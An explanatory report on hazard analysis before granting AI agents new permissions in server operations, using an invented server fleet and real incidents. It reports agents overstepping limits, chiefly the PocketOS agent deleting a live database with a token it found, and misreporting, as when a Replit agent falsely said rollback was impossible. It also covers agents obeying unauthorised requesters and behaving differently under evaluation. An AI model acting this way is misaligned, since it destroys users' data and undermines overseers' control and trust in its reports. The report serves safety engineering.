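# Hazard analysis before AI agents receive new permissions in maintenance and operations

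## What changes when an AI agent is given a new permission?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Companies that run large computer systems use agents to watch servers, trace faults and, increasingly, restart machines or change settings. In industrial plants, similar systems forecast which machines will need repair and advise the people who maintain them. An agent's permissions are the actions it is allowed to take in a system. They differ from the model's abilities, since a model may be able to write a command that deletes a database while the agent has no means of running it. Hazard analysis identifies in advance how a system could reach a state that leads to harm. It should be done before an agent receives each new permission, because the permission determines how much of the system a wrong choice by the model can affect.

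An invented company has 400 servers in 20 groups of 20. Its agent checks which software updates are outstanding and proposes them to a technician, who installs them. The company makes 1,000 server updates a month. It now wants the agent to install the updates and reboot the servers without waiting for a person. The model and its proposals would stay the same, but a bad proposal would reach the servers before a technician had looked at it.

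### The parts of an agent

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent as a model together with its tools, data sources, memory, goals, privileges and triggers. In the server example, the tools are the commands for listing, installing and rebooting, and the credentials are the account and keys those commands run under. The memory holds records of earlier faults and repairs. A trigger is a condition that starts the agent's work, such as the release of an update or an alarm at night.

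Ordinary software connects these parts. *AGATE* (2026), a paper on defending agents at run time, calls this software the harness. The harness registers the tools, assembles the text that the model receives, passes on the model's commands and sends approval requests to a person. Every action that the model starts on the host machine goes through the harness, so it is the natural place to set limits. But *AGATE* (2026) also points out that a command can start further processes or remote services that the harness cannot observe. A reboot command, for example, appears as one line in the harness's log but may start a dozen scripts on the server.

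An agent's credentials can change within minutes while everything else stays the same. For example, the account of Microsoft's operations agent for Azure may have only read access. If a user asks the agent to restart a service, it requests an administrator's authorisation, uses that for the one operation and then returns to its own account.

Most of the daily work is investigation. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells an agent that checks the health of resources, looks for patterns in past incidents, tracks software deployments and reviews code changes before release. The agent is meant to shorten investigations. An AWS architect quoted in InfoQ (2026) describes an engineer woken at two in the morning who has to piece together data from several sources, which routinely takes hours. Less has been published so far about industrial maintenance. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng,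 Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from ExxonMobil, places predictive maintenance among the systems that help people decide, and its scheme permits these systems to do no more than advise.

### From reading to destructive action

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's tools into those that read, those that propose and those that execute. For hazard analysis, it helps to divide the tools that execute again by whether anyone can undo the result.

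| Step | On the 400 servers | What a mistake does |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | List software versions, read logs and settings | Misinforms staff or exposes secrets |
| Proposing | Draft an update plan for one group | Leads a technician to approve a bad plan |
| Reversible change | Install an update, with the old version at hand | Takes servers out until someone restores them |
| Destructive action | Delete disks or backups | Leaves nothing to restore |

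Whether a change is reversible depends on the tool and on how hard the change is to undo in practice. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates reversibility from the question of who authorised the action. This distinction is easy to lose in practice, but a manager's signature does not make a deletion recoverable. Zheng and colleagues note that an agent can take back a change it commits to a code archive but not commands it sends to a chemical process. Server updates fall between the two, since they are reversible if the old version is available and the machine still starts. The database deletion at the software company PocketOS belongs in the last row of the table.

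There is less research on the lower rows of that table. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) graded 22 systems built on language models by what each did in its evaluation without a new human decision. Fourteen gave advice, six carried out their own read-only investigations and two could make changes. Those two worked within narrow limits, and neither had been measured against outcomes in live service. Bilal and colleagues, who chose their systems by other criteria, put five of 13 in their write-limited class. Four of the five executed changes, but the class also includes planners that only propose them. They too found no system whose evaluation covered the whole chain of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback (returning the system to a known good state).

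Read-only access can cause harm, though designers often treat it as safe. *A Context-Aware LLM-Based Action Safety Evaluator for Automation Agents* (Lin and Milani Fard, 2025) describes a safety checker that assumes read-only operations are harmless, then explains why that assumption may fail. A query can return passwords and access keys, and it can also serve as reconnaissance, since an attacker can use a list of the busiest processes to decide which ones to kill. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) likewise lists credentials in configuration files among the things a compromised agent may leak. The server agent reads configuration files to find version numbers, and the same files may contain the database password. Its ordinary output, a list of machines that lack a security update, would also be useful to an intruder.

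### Loss, hazard, risk, margin and blast radius

A loss is an outcome that the people concerned will not accept. For the server company, a loss might be an outage of several hours or the destruction of customers' data.

A hazard is a state of the system that, under unfavourable conditions, leads to a loss. If the company's service needs 360 working servers at its busiest hour, having fewer than 360 is a hazard. Nobody would notice the shortage at four in the morning, but it would make the service fail at the busiest hour. The system can enter this state even if nothing is broken. For example, if the agent reboots three groups of servers at once, only 340 servers may remain available even though each reboot goes perfectly. Inaction can also be hazardous. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent whose goal is to maximise uptime and which disables security updates because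 they require reboots.

The safety margin is the distance between normal work and a loss, measured in time, spare capacity or remaining safeguards. The company has 40 spare servers, equal to two groups, and only 20 while one group reboots. The technician who checks each update before installing it is also a safeguard. Removing that check reduces the margin even if the agent never makes a mistake.

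Blast radius is how much of the system one wrong action can damage. If the install command accepts only one group at a time, a faulty update disables 20 servers, which the margin can cover when no other group is down. The same error by the same model can disable all 400 if the command accepts a list of any length.

Risk depends on both how likely a loss is and how bad it would be, so an average error rate is a poor guide to it. Suppose a company with 400 servers makes 1,000 server updates a month, and an average of one fails. If the failures happen one at a time, the company will hardly notice them. If one faulty update instead disables all 400 servers once every 400 months, the average is still one server a month, but the whole service goes down.

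### What counts as a new permission

An AI agent gains a new permission when the company gives it a new tool, a wider scope or a new combination of tools, removes a confirmation, or lets it run unattended for longer, even if nobody there would call the change a permission.

The simplest case is a new tool. AWS used to advise customers to give its operations agent read-only rights, but on 25 August 2026 the agent gained the ability to make changes. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, enabled this ability in a demonstration account and examined how the controls worked. The standard role permits nearly everything outside account and identity management, but AWS treats it as an upper limit. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) describes its purpose as "operator-approved mutations", and according to AWS's *ApprovalAction* the agent pauses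 until a person approves or rejects the operation. The temporary credentials then cover only that operation, and the agent does not carry out deletions even after approval. In Takayama's trial, one repair failed because AWS did not yet support the action, and another, for a missing network route, succeeded after a click to approve it. This demonstration by one engineer shows that the controls exist but gives little evidence of how well they work when operations are under strain.

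Counting an agent's tools can mislead, because some tools contain hundreds of others. Microsoft tells customers that its agent can run any action available in the Azure command line. An inventory would list this as one tool, but it in effect gives the agent access to the whole cloud account, within the limits of the agent's credentials.

Scope covers what a tool can access and who can direct it. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that has broad write access across the file system so that it can install patches. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. It does both, even though the insider is outside the privileged IT group. Scope that includes the agent's own settings poses a particular danger. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, agents can freely edit files in the user's project folders but must ask before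 writing elsewhere in the home directory, because a write to the agent's configuration could change its permissions.

Confirmation means a person's approval of one particular action before it runs. Microsoft separates this from access. Permissions determine whether its agent can reach a resource, and the run mode determines whether the agent asks first. Microsoft advises starting with approvals, watching for two to four weeks, and then dropping them for the patterns that staff consistently approve. The server company, which updates group by group, would make between 23 and 46 decisions in that period. A fault that occurs once in a hundred decisions has a 63 per cent chance of not appearing in 46. Confirmation can also be missing without anyone having decided to remove it. The approve and deny buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure, so emails and messages go out without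 them, and new incident plans and scheduled tasks default to the autonomous mode.

Letting an agent run longer unattended increases the number of actions that can follow a first mistake, even though its tools and targets stay the same. An agent that must report after each group of 20 servers can damage 20 before someone looks. If it may work through the night at one group every 15 minutes, it will reach all 400 servers in five hours. Bilal and colleagues recommend budgets for tool calls, time and risk, with a rule that the agent stops or calls for help when it uses one up.

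Hazards from combined permissions are the hardest to see, because each grant looks reasonable to the person who makes it. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) treats this as a gap in authorisation itself, since each call can pass its own check while the sequence does more than any one policy was meant to allow. For example, if the server agent can both read configuration files and open support tickets with an outside supplier, it can send a password out of the company.

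Some changes alter the risk without changing the permission. A new model version may use the same tools differently, and the Australian Signals Directorate advises retesting agents when their model, tools or resource access changes. If traffic grows until the service needs 380 servers at its busiest hour, a routine reboot of one group uses up the entire margin. Zhao and colleagues warn that a procedure stored in an agent's memory can become unsafe once the system has changed. AWS maintains the list of actions that its agent supports, so a customer with the broad standard role may find that the agent can propose and, after approval, carry out something new, even though the customer changed no setting. All of these changes call for a review of the analysis, though not always a full repeat.

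### Why the analysis comes before the grant

Before the company gives an agent permission to install updates, it can restrict the install command to one group by changing a setting. A year later, that restriction may be harder to impose because the company has dropped the night shift and other programs expect every server to be up to date by morning. The Australian Signals Directorate gives an invented example of a purchasing agent whose permissions the organisation reviewed only at deployment. Other agents came to rely on its outputs, and an attacker who broke into a minor tool it used inherited its access to contracts and payments. The example includes no cost figures. The argument that early analysis is cheapest is strong, but it rests on how hard it is to withdraw something that others depend on. Granting the permission also takes away a source of evidence, because the company can compare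 the agent's proposals with an independent judgement only while a technician decides on each update.

Testing the model cannot replace hazard analysis. Bilal and colleagues attribute operational results to the whole system unless an experiment isolates the model from its tools, data and control logic. Zheng and colleagues judge how much autonomy to permit by considering the full operating environment, including the organisation's procedures, and accept that a weaker system may deserve more autonomy than a stronger one if its scope is narrow enough. Models may also behave differently when they are being evaluated. Even if a model behaved the same way in testing as in use, and picked the right update 999 times in 1,000, the test would not show whether the command accepts 20 servers or 400, whether a second group is already down, or whether anyone would notice a problem in time. For this reason,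 the Australian Signals Directorate calls analysis of single components insufficient and recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe commands and missing feedback as well as broken parts.

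## What has gone wrong when agents had more access than they needed?

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and customer records. The agent sent one valid command and PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, carried it out, with no malfunction or attack involved. The two companies' published accounts agree on the command but disagree on some of the circumstances.

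### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave this account of the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026), which he posted on X the next day. PocketOS was using Cursor, a programming tool whose agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes. It encountered a credential mismatch, which roughly means that a login or key was not the one the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database on Railway.

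The agent needed a token for this, a string of characters that gives access to Railway's API (the interface through which programs send Railway commands). It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes, including the one with his customers' live data. The agent sent a single deletion request, and the API ran it without requiring confirmation. Crane said this took nine seconds.

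The backups were lost too, because Railway kept them on the same volume. According to the Railway documentation Crane quotes, wiping a volume deletes all backups. The most recent copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived at rental offices to collect their cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his clients rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

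When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the data. It recovered the data soon afterwards. In Railway's statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab reports that the customer has all its data back. Railway keeps a second set of backups at another site in case of fires or hardware failures, and the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable on the dashboard. Crane confirmed the recovery, telling ABC News that Railway's chief executive had restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Railway counts the 30 minutes from when the two men made contact, more than a day into the outage.

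Reports from the first days are out of date on the recovery. Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months, and The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* (2026) described a partial backup with significant gaps. Both relied on Crane's account from before the recovery.

Retellings also differ from Crane's account of the task. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) reports that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation writes that the developer gave the model access to the live system. Crane, the only first-hand source on the task, describes a job in staging and a token that the agent came across. In the retellings, the access came from a poor decision, but in Crane's version nobody decided to grant it, so a hazard analysis that listed only the permissions PocketOS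 had knowingly granted would have missed the one that destroyed the database.

Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane complained that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access, from a whole account down to a single project, and says PocketOS's token had the widest. He concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Each side seems partly right. A project token limited to the staging environment should have kept the agent away from the live data. But the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes mostly limit where a token works, while Crane wanted to limit what it could do. Abdelwahab mentions limits on actions only for outside applications that act on a user's behalf.

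Railway then changed its API. Customers already had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through the dashboard, but deletions made through the API took effect immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, announced the same delay, known as soft deletion, for the API. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups. These changes would have spared PocketOS most of its outage, but they work only if somebody notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a volume at six on a Friday evening, the data is gone by six on Sunday, before the office opens. A delay on deleting volumes also doesn't help if an agent empties the tables inside a database and leaves the volume in place.

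### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had made the deletion and published its reply as a written confession. The agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. News reports repeated the reply widely. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* (2026), Darren Guccione, head of the security company Keeper Security, called the explanation revealing because the agent "articulated that it guessed".

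The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it deleted the database. A language model has no record of the computation that produced an earlier command. It generates a likely reply from the conversation so far, including its rules, the command and the user's question. When asked why it deleted a database against instructions, it is likely to list the instructions it broke, whatever led to the deletion. Commenters on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, objected to the word "confession" for this reason. Any notes the model wrote before it sent the command would be better evidence, because the outcome could not have influenced them.

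The rule against destructive actions that the agent quotes in its reply concerns commands in git, the program developers use to track versions of their code. The agent deleted the volume through Railway's API, which has nothing to do with git. Read literally, the rule it confessed to breaking did not cover what it had done. This suggests that the prohibition had a gap, which calls for a different remedy than if the agent had ignored a clear prohibition, as its confession implies.

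A log would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation, but no log can confirm what it "guessed". An investigator would learn more by recreating the situation in a copy of the system and running the agent many times to see how often it chooses deletion. Even a fully accurate reply from the agent would explain only why it sent the command, not why the token worked or why the backups were on the same volume.

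Agents can also misjudge the state of a system after a failure. In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a service for building software with AI, deleted a user's database and told him that rollback was impossible. Vanlightly recounts that the user tried the rollback anyway and got his data back. The agent's permission to delete the database created the hazard, and its false report could have made the loss permanent if the user had believed it. He needed a way to see which restore points existed without relying on the agent. Vanlightly concludes that designers should plan for repair from the start, since an agent that breaks something may be unable to fix it.

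### An inherited role at Amazon

The Financial Times reported that a system used by AWS customers went down in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change it. According to The Standard's summary of that report, the interruption lasted 13 hours and Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* (2026), the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people, and AWS never made its internal report public.

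Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and had nothing to do with AI. It said the fault briefly interrupted one service in one of its 39 regions: Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend. It also said it had received no inquiries about the fault. The newspaper had also reported an earlier outage involving a different AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", as quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down* (2026).

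Both sides accept that somebody had more access than intended. A forum thread that quotes the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, includes Amazon's statement that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS* (2026), a second-hand account, adds that the agent inherited the engineer's permissions and so never triggered the usual approval by several people. If that is right, the company required two or more people to approve a large change, but the engineer's role allowed an agent to make one without that approval.

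A hazard analysis does not need to settle whether the outage was "user error" or "AI error". The misconfigured role was the hazard, and the agent's choice to delete the environment was the unfavourable condition that turned it into an outage. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but neither side offers evidence on whether an engineer would have chosen to.

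### A lost television season

The most recent case is the least certain. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had erased the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge*. Its unnamed sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. The broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

TV4's explanation changed within days. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* (2026, in Russian), the broadcaster first said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director then denied that an agent had acted on its own and said the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. Finally, TV4 announced that its investigation had found a "human factor" at Mastiff and no fault of AI. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes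 TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (2026) notes that nobody has reported what the agent's job on the server was.

"Human factor" could mean that an employee deleted the files, or that an employee gave an agent the power to delete them. Until TV4 or Mastiff publishes details, the case is poor evidence about agents. It is better evidence about backups, because all parties who have commented agree that the edit was lost and only the raw footage survived.

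### Could an analysis have found these hazards?

| Case | Permission | Hazard | Missing safeguard | Chance of finding it beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A key to the whole account, left in a file | The agent can delete live data and its backups together | A narrower key, a delay before deletion, separate backups | Good for the deletion call and the backups, less so for the key |
| Replit | Deleting the database it worked on | Live data is within the agent's reach | A barrier to deletion, and a view of restore points that does not depend on the agent | Good |
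| AWS | An engineer's role, which the agent reportedly inherited | One role can delete a live environment without a second approval | A check that the role matches the written rule | Good, if someone compares the two |
| Television edit | Reportedly, access to the production server | The server holds the only usable copy | A backup that staff have tried to restore | Good for the backup; the agent's part is unknown |

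The last column is a judgement made after the loss, when its cause was known and other possible failures were easy to overlook. Before the loss, PocketOS had many files, keys and suppliers, and most of the things that could have gone wrong with them never did. A fair test uses only facts the company could have obtained at the time.

PocketOS's case meets that test fairly well, at least in part. Eleven days before the deletion, a customer had asked Railway for help after using the same API call to delete the wrong volume, which held live data (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the call deletes a volume immediately and permanently, that the 48-hour recovery window applies only to the dashboard, and that the documentation included a warning. Crane also found the sentence about backups in the documentation. Anyone who had asked what would happen if the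 call were given the wrong volume could have had the answer within an hour.

The danger in the token was harder to spot. Crane says that nothing warned him of its powers, and Railway accepts that its page was unclear. PocketOS could have discovered those powers by trying the token on an empty test volume, but only if someone had suspected that a token made for web domains could do more. Cursor, in documentation that Crane quotes, promised guardrails that can stop commands that might destroy live systems, and Crane later told ABC News, "I thought we were protected." An analyst who trusted the documentation would have counted those guardrails as a safeguard.

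The useful questions in a hazard analysis are which keys the agent can read, what is the worst that each key allows, and whether the backups would survive it. Answering them does not require predicting the exact chain of events, and no analysis would have predicted that a credential mismatch in staging would lead an agent to delete a live volume. For the company with 400 servers, the same questions apply to every configuration file that its agent opens to look up a version number.

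At PocketOS, a narrower token, a delayed deletion or separate backups would each have prevented the loss or cut it short, but hindsight makes it tempting to name only one safeguard as missing. Crane mainly asked for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. Several commenters on Hacker News thought a prompt inside the API would be useless because the agent would answer yes, and they blamed the token's privileges and Crane's lack of an outside backup. Crane and the commenters each chose safeguards that someone else should have supplied. One advantage of doing the analysis in advance is that nobody yet has to defend their own conduct.

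### The limits of incident collections

Public collections of such cases can preserve early errors. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, has an AI-written summary that reports "significant data loss" but does not mention the recovery. A report in the AI Incident Database repeats Crane's early claims that Railway's tokens cannot be limited to narrower permissions and that the company offered no way to recover the data. A reader who finds the same claim in five places may think that five sources support it, when all five go back to one post on X.

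A bigger problem is that a collection of failures leaves out the actions that went well, so it can't show how often agents fail. Suppose a collection lists ten cases in a year in which agents deleted live data. If agents ran a million commands that could have done this, the rate is one in 100,000. If they ran a billion, it is one in 100 million. A comparison with human staff would also need the number of deletions people make by mistake and the number of such commands they run.

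The cases that reach the public are also an unrepresentative sample. On 13 April a customer lost live data through a Railway API call, and the forum thread about it received one reply. On 24 April an agent made the same call, and Crane's post about it has had more than 6.8 million views, by Leib's count. Anyone who collects cases from the news will find only the second, and may conclude that the danger lies in the agent, although the call was dangerous for anyone who made it. Good safeguards also distort the sample. Railway's customers can now undo a deletion for 48 hours, so agents may make the same mistake just as often without anyone writing about it.

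Companies that sell protection have their own reasons for choosing which incidents to publicize. Aaron Rose of the security firm Check Point told ITPro that "many more incidents" were unfolding quietly, but the article gives no figure. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) recounts a series of database deletions to introduce a new version of Madden's company's database software. The incidents may all be real, but vendors tend to notice the failures their products address, such as lost databases or stolen keys, so their lists are weak evidence of which failures are most common.

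The company with 400 servers is in a better position than any of these collectors because its own records include both successful and failed updates.

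## How is a hazard analysis of a new permission carried out?

STPA starts from the losses that people want to avoid and works back to the commands that could cause them. Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out the procedure in a handbook for engineers. In its four steps, analysts name the losses and hazards, map who controls what, look for commands that could lead to a hazard, and look for the causes of those commands.

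Older methods such as FMEA and HAZOP mostly start from a failure or a deviation, whereas STPA also covers accidents in which no part breaks. One of the handbook's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose leg sensors gave a false signal as the legs unfolded. The software treated the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. The false signal was normal for those sensors, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements.

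Google applies STPA to its own computer operations. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), a set of workshop slides from MIT and Google, works through the rollback of a faulty software version. The company with 400 servers can apply the same steps to "install update and reboot", the command it wants its agent to send unattended.

### Losses and hazards

The people with a stake in the system choose the losses. A loss should not name a cause, because an entry such as "agent error" would draw attention away from other routes to the same outcome. The server company chooses three:

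- Customers cannot use the service for several hours.
- Customers' data is gone for good.
- An outsider obtains customers' data.

It then looks for system states that could lead to these losses. Three of its 20 server groups each hold a full copy of the customers' data, which matters for the last hazard in the table.

| Hazard | State of the system | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Too few servers | Fewer than 360 servers can answer requests | Long outage |
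| Overdue fixes | Servers still have a known security flaw 14 days after the fix came out | Stolen or destroyed data |
| Single copy | Some customers' data is on only one working server | Destroyed data |

In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas require a hazard to be a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss, that the system's designers or operators can influence, and that nobody ever wants. "Criminals are scanning for weak servers" is not a hazard because the company cannot control criminals. "A server is rebooting" does not qualify either, because the company cannot install updates without reboots. "The agent misreads the inventory" is a possible cause of a hazard and belongs in a later step. Leveson and Thomas also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since the list is meant to define what unsafe means, and they suggest listing at most seven to ten hazards.

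The analysts reverse each hazard to get a first safety constraint, such as "at least 360 servers must be able to answer requests". A second constraint requires that, if the first is violated, someone finds out and further reboots stop. Neither constraint should prescribe a technical solution at this stage, because the analysts don't yet know where the danger comes from.

### Who commands whom

The next step is to draw a diagram, called a control structure in STPA, in which commands run down and feedback runs up. Each person or program that gives commands has some picture of the system's current state, which Leveson and Thomas call a process model, and some way of choosing what to do.

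The operations manager is at the top of the server company's diagram. She grants the agent's permissions, sets deadlines for security fixes and reads a weekly report. Below her is the technician on duty, who gives the agent tasks through a ticket queue and can pause it from a dashboard. He sees the agent's messages and the monitoring system's alarms.

The agent sends its command to the update service, a program that copies software to the servers and restarts them. The command names an update and a list of servers. The update service replies with "success" or "failure". The agent also reads the inventory, a database that shows which version each server runs and whether it is in use. The inventory refreshes once an hour. The technician can also command the servers directly, for example to take some out for repair.

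Drawing the diagram can expose flaws before anyone looks for unsafe commands. Leveson and Thomas mention controllers that lack the feedback they need and pairs of controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same equipment. The server company has both problems. The agent receives feedback from the update service but none from a rebooted server, and the agent and the technician can each take servers out of use without notifying the other.

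Drawing the structure as it was before the grant also helps. When the technician installed the updates, he not only checked the agent's proposals but also knew when a colleague had taken a group of servers down, and he waited for one group to come back before starting the next. Nobody had written these tasks into a procedure, so the company could remove them without noticing. The handbook's remedy is to list each controller's responsibilities and then work out what it must know to fulfil them. Whoever is responsible for keeping 360 servers working must know how many are working now, and an hourly inventory cannot provide that.

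Google engineers writing for USENIX, an association for people who build and run computer systems, use a checklist of four things a controller needs: a goal, a means of acting, a model of the system and a way to observe its state. The server agent is weakest on observation, which the company could easily miss because a demonstration would mostly show the agent's ability to act.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

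An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. The hazard can arise because the controller gives the command, withholds it, gives it at the wrong time, or continues it for the wrong length of time. A complete entry names the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard. The context is essential because nobody would build a command that was always harmful. It must describe the real state of the servers, not what the agent believes that state to be.

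| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not send the command by the fourteenth day after a security fix comes out | Overdue fixes |
| Given when it does harm | The agent sends the command for a group of 20 when more than 20 other servers are out of use | Too few servers |
| Given when it does harm | The agent sends the command for more than 40 servers at once | Too few servers |
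| Too early | The agent sends the command for one data group before a repaired server in another has got its copy of the data back | Single copy |
| Too late | The agent starts a five-hour run three hours before the deadline for a fix | Overdue fixes |
| Wrong order | The agent updates the servers that customers use before the login servers, whose old version cannot work with the new one | Too few servers |
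| Stopped too soon | The agent ends a run after nine groups and leaves 220 servers with a security flaw | Overdue fixes |
| Continued too long | The agent goes on to further groups after updated servers have failed to restart | Too few servers |

The figures come from the margin of 40 servers. If 20 are already out of use, rebooting one more group leaves exactly 360 in use, but if 21 are out, it leaves 359.

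The last two rows apply only to commands that have a duration. A single reboot doesn't count as one, but a run through all 20 groups does, because it lasts five hours at 15 minutes per group. Thomas and colleagues also treat a rollback as a command with a duration, because an engineer may stop it while part of the service is still running the faulty version.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, but analysts who use them can still overlook a context. Someone who has never seen an update break the login servers may leave that row out. The technicians who install updates today are most likely to know about such cases, so they should take part in the analysis.

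An entry stays in the table even if a safeguard already exists. For example, the update service might limit each command to 20 servers, but someone could raise the limit or the check could fail. The table therefore lists what the company must prevent, without estimating how likely each case is.

The same four types apply to the people who supervise the agent. In Thomas and colleagues' example, an engineer causes harm by rolling back to a version that has a security hole or is incompatible with the database's current structure. The engineer also causes harm by not rolling back while the current version corrupts data. A technician who stops the agent halfway through a run can also leave servers without a fix.

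### Why the agent might reboot too many servers

The last step is to work back from an unsafe control action to its causes. In their slides, Thomas and colleagues sort these causes into four classes. The controller may make a bad decision even though its information is correct. Its information may be wrong or missing. Its command may be lost, delayed or altered on the way. Or the equipment may receive the command but not respond as it should. The company applies these classes to the case where the agent reboots a group of 20 servers while more than 20 others are out of use.

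The agent may act on a stale inventory. At 14:00 the inventory refreshes and shows 400 servers in use. At 14:05 the technician takes out two groups to replace their disks, which leaves 360. At 14:10 the agent reads the inventory, which still shows 400, and sends the command to take out another group. Only 340 remain, and if this is the busiest hour, the service fails. The agent, the inventory and the technician have all worked as intended. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), one strength of STPA for AI systems is that it can find losses that occur while every part of a control loop works properly.

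Outdated information contributed to an AWS outage in October 2025 that involved no AI. According to AWS's summary, several copies of a program were applying plans for the network addresses of the company's database service, DynamoDB. Each copy checked at the start that its plan was newer than the last one applied. One copy ran unusually slowly, and its check, though correct when made, was out of date by the time it acted, so it overwrote a newer plan with a much older one.

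The update service replies "success" when a server has accepted the software and begun to restart, which can mislead the agent if the restart fails. Suppose an update prevents servers from starting again. The agent receives 20 success messages for the first group and moves on to the next. When it sends the command for the third group, half an hour after the first, 40 servers are already out of use. The third command raises the total to 60, and the agent has received a success message for every one of them. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar problem in aircraft brakes, where a sensor correctly reports zero wheel speed because the wheels have locked, although the aircraft is still moving.

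A 2021 outage at Google began with wrong feedback. The USENIX article describes an automatic system that reduced the computing resources allowed to programs that consistently used less than they had. The system received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, and it calculated a new allowance below what the service needed. It waited several weeks before making the cut so that someone could object, but nobody received a message about the pending cut, and the outage followed. The article reports that engineers had paid much more attention to how the system calculated allowances than to where its usage figures came from, and that the same imbalance has since been found in other systems. This is Google's account of its own experience, but it gives analysts a good reason to examine the feedback as closely as the commands.

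The agent may follow an instruction from someone without authority. For example, a developer outside the operations team writes in the ticket queue that version 8.2 must be on every server before a two o'clock demonstration, and that operations has agreed. The agent takes its tasks from the queue, so it starts installing the version on several groups of servers at once. Even if its information about the servers is accurate, it cannot tell who is entitled to give the order.

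There is some evidence that agents follow such requests. In a case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people who did not own the agents asked them to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails. The agents complied with most of the requests, disclosing 124 email records, and refused only those that looked openly suspicious. The study shows that this cause is realistic, but not how often it would occur in a maintenance system with its own access checks.

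One such order is the insider's request, in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The patch fits the company's table, but deleting the logs leads to none of the three hazards. Leveson and Thomas treat such a mismatch as a sign that a hazard may be missing. Without the logs, the company could not tell whether an intruder had been in its network or what they had taken. It therefore adds missing records as a fourth hazard, meaning that the company lacks a complete record of its network traffic and server changes.

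Besides analysing the new command, the analysts must therefore list what else the agent could do with the access that the command requires.

Some faults occur after the agent has chosen what to do. The agent may send its command, get no reply and send it again. If the update service stores both copies, the second may run an hour later, when other servers are down. Or the update service may restart a server that then hangs because its disk is full. The agent's choice is reasonable in both cases, so better instructions to the model would not help.

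### Why the agent might leave servers without updates

Some of the same faults can make the agent withhold an update. If the inventory wrongly shows the new version on a server, or a success message is false, the agent has no reason to send the command again.

A badly chosen goal can have this effect even if all the information is correct. The Australian Signals Directorate's uptime agent, which disables security updates, is an example. Suppose the server company likewise tells its agent to keep the servers running as much as possible. Every reboot reduces running time, but a missing security fix doesn't until an intruder uses the flaw. More accurate monitoring would not remove this cause, because the agent already has the information that the fixes are missing.

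If the company instead tells the agent to clear outstanding updates as quickly as possible, the agent could take too many servers down, because rebooting several groups at once serves that goal best. Whichever goal the company chooses, it also needs to limit how many servers can be down at once and set a deadline for fixes.

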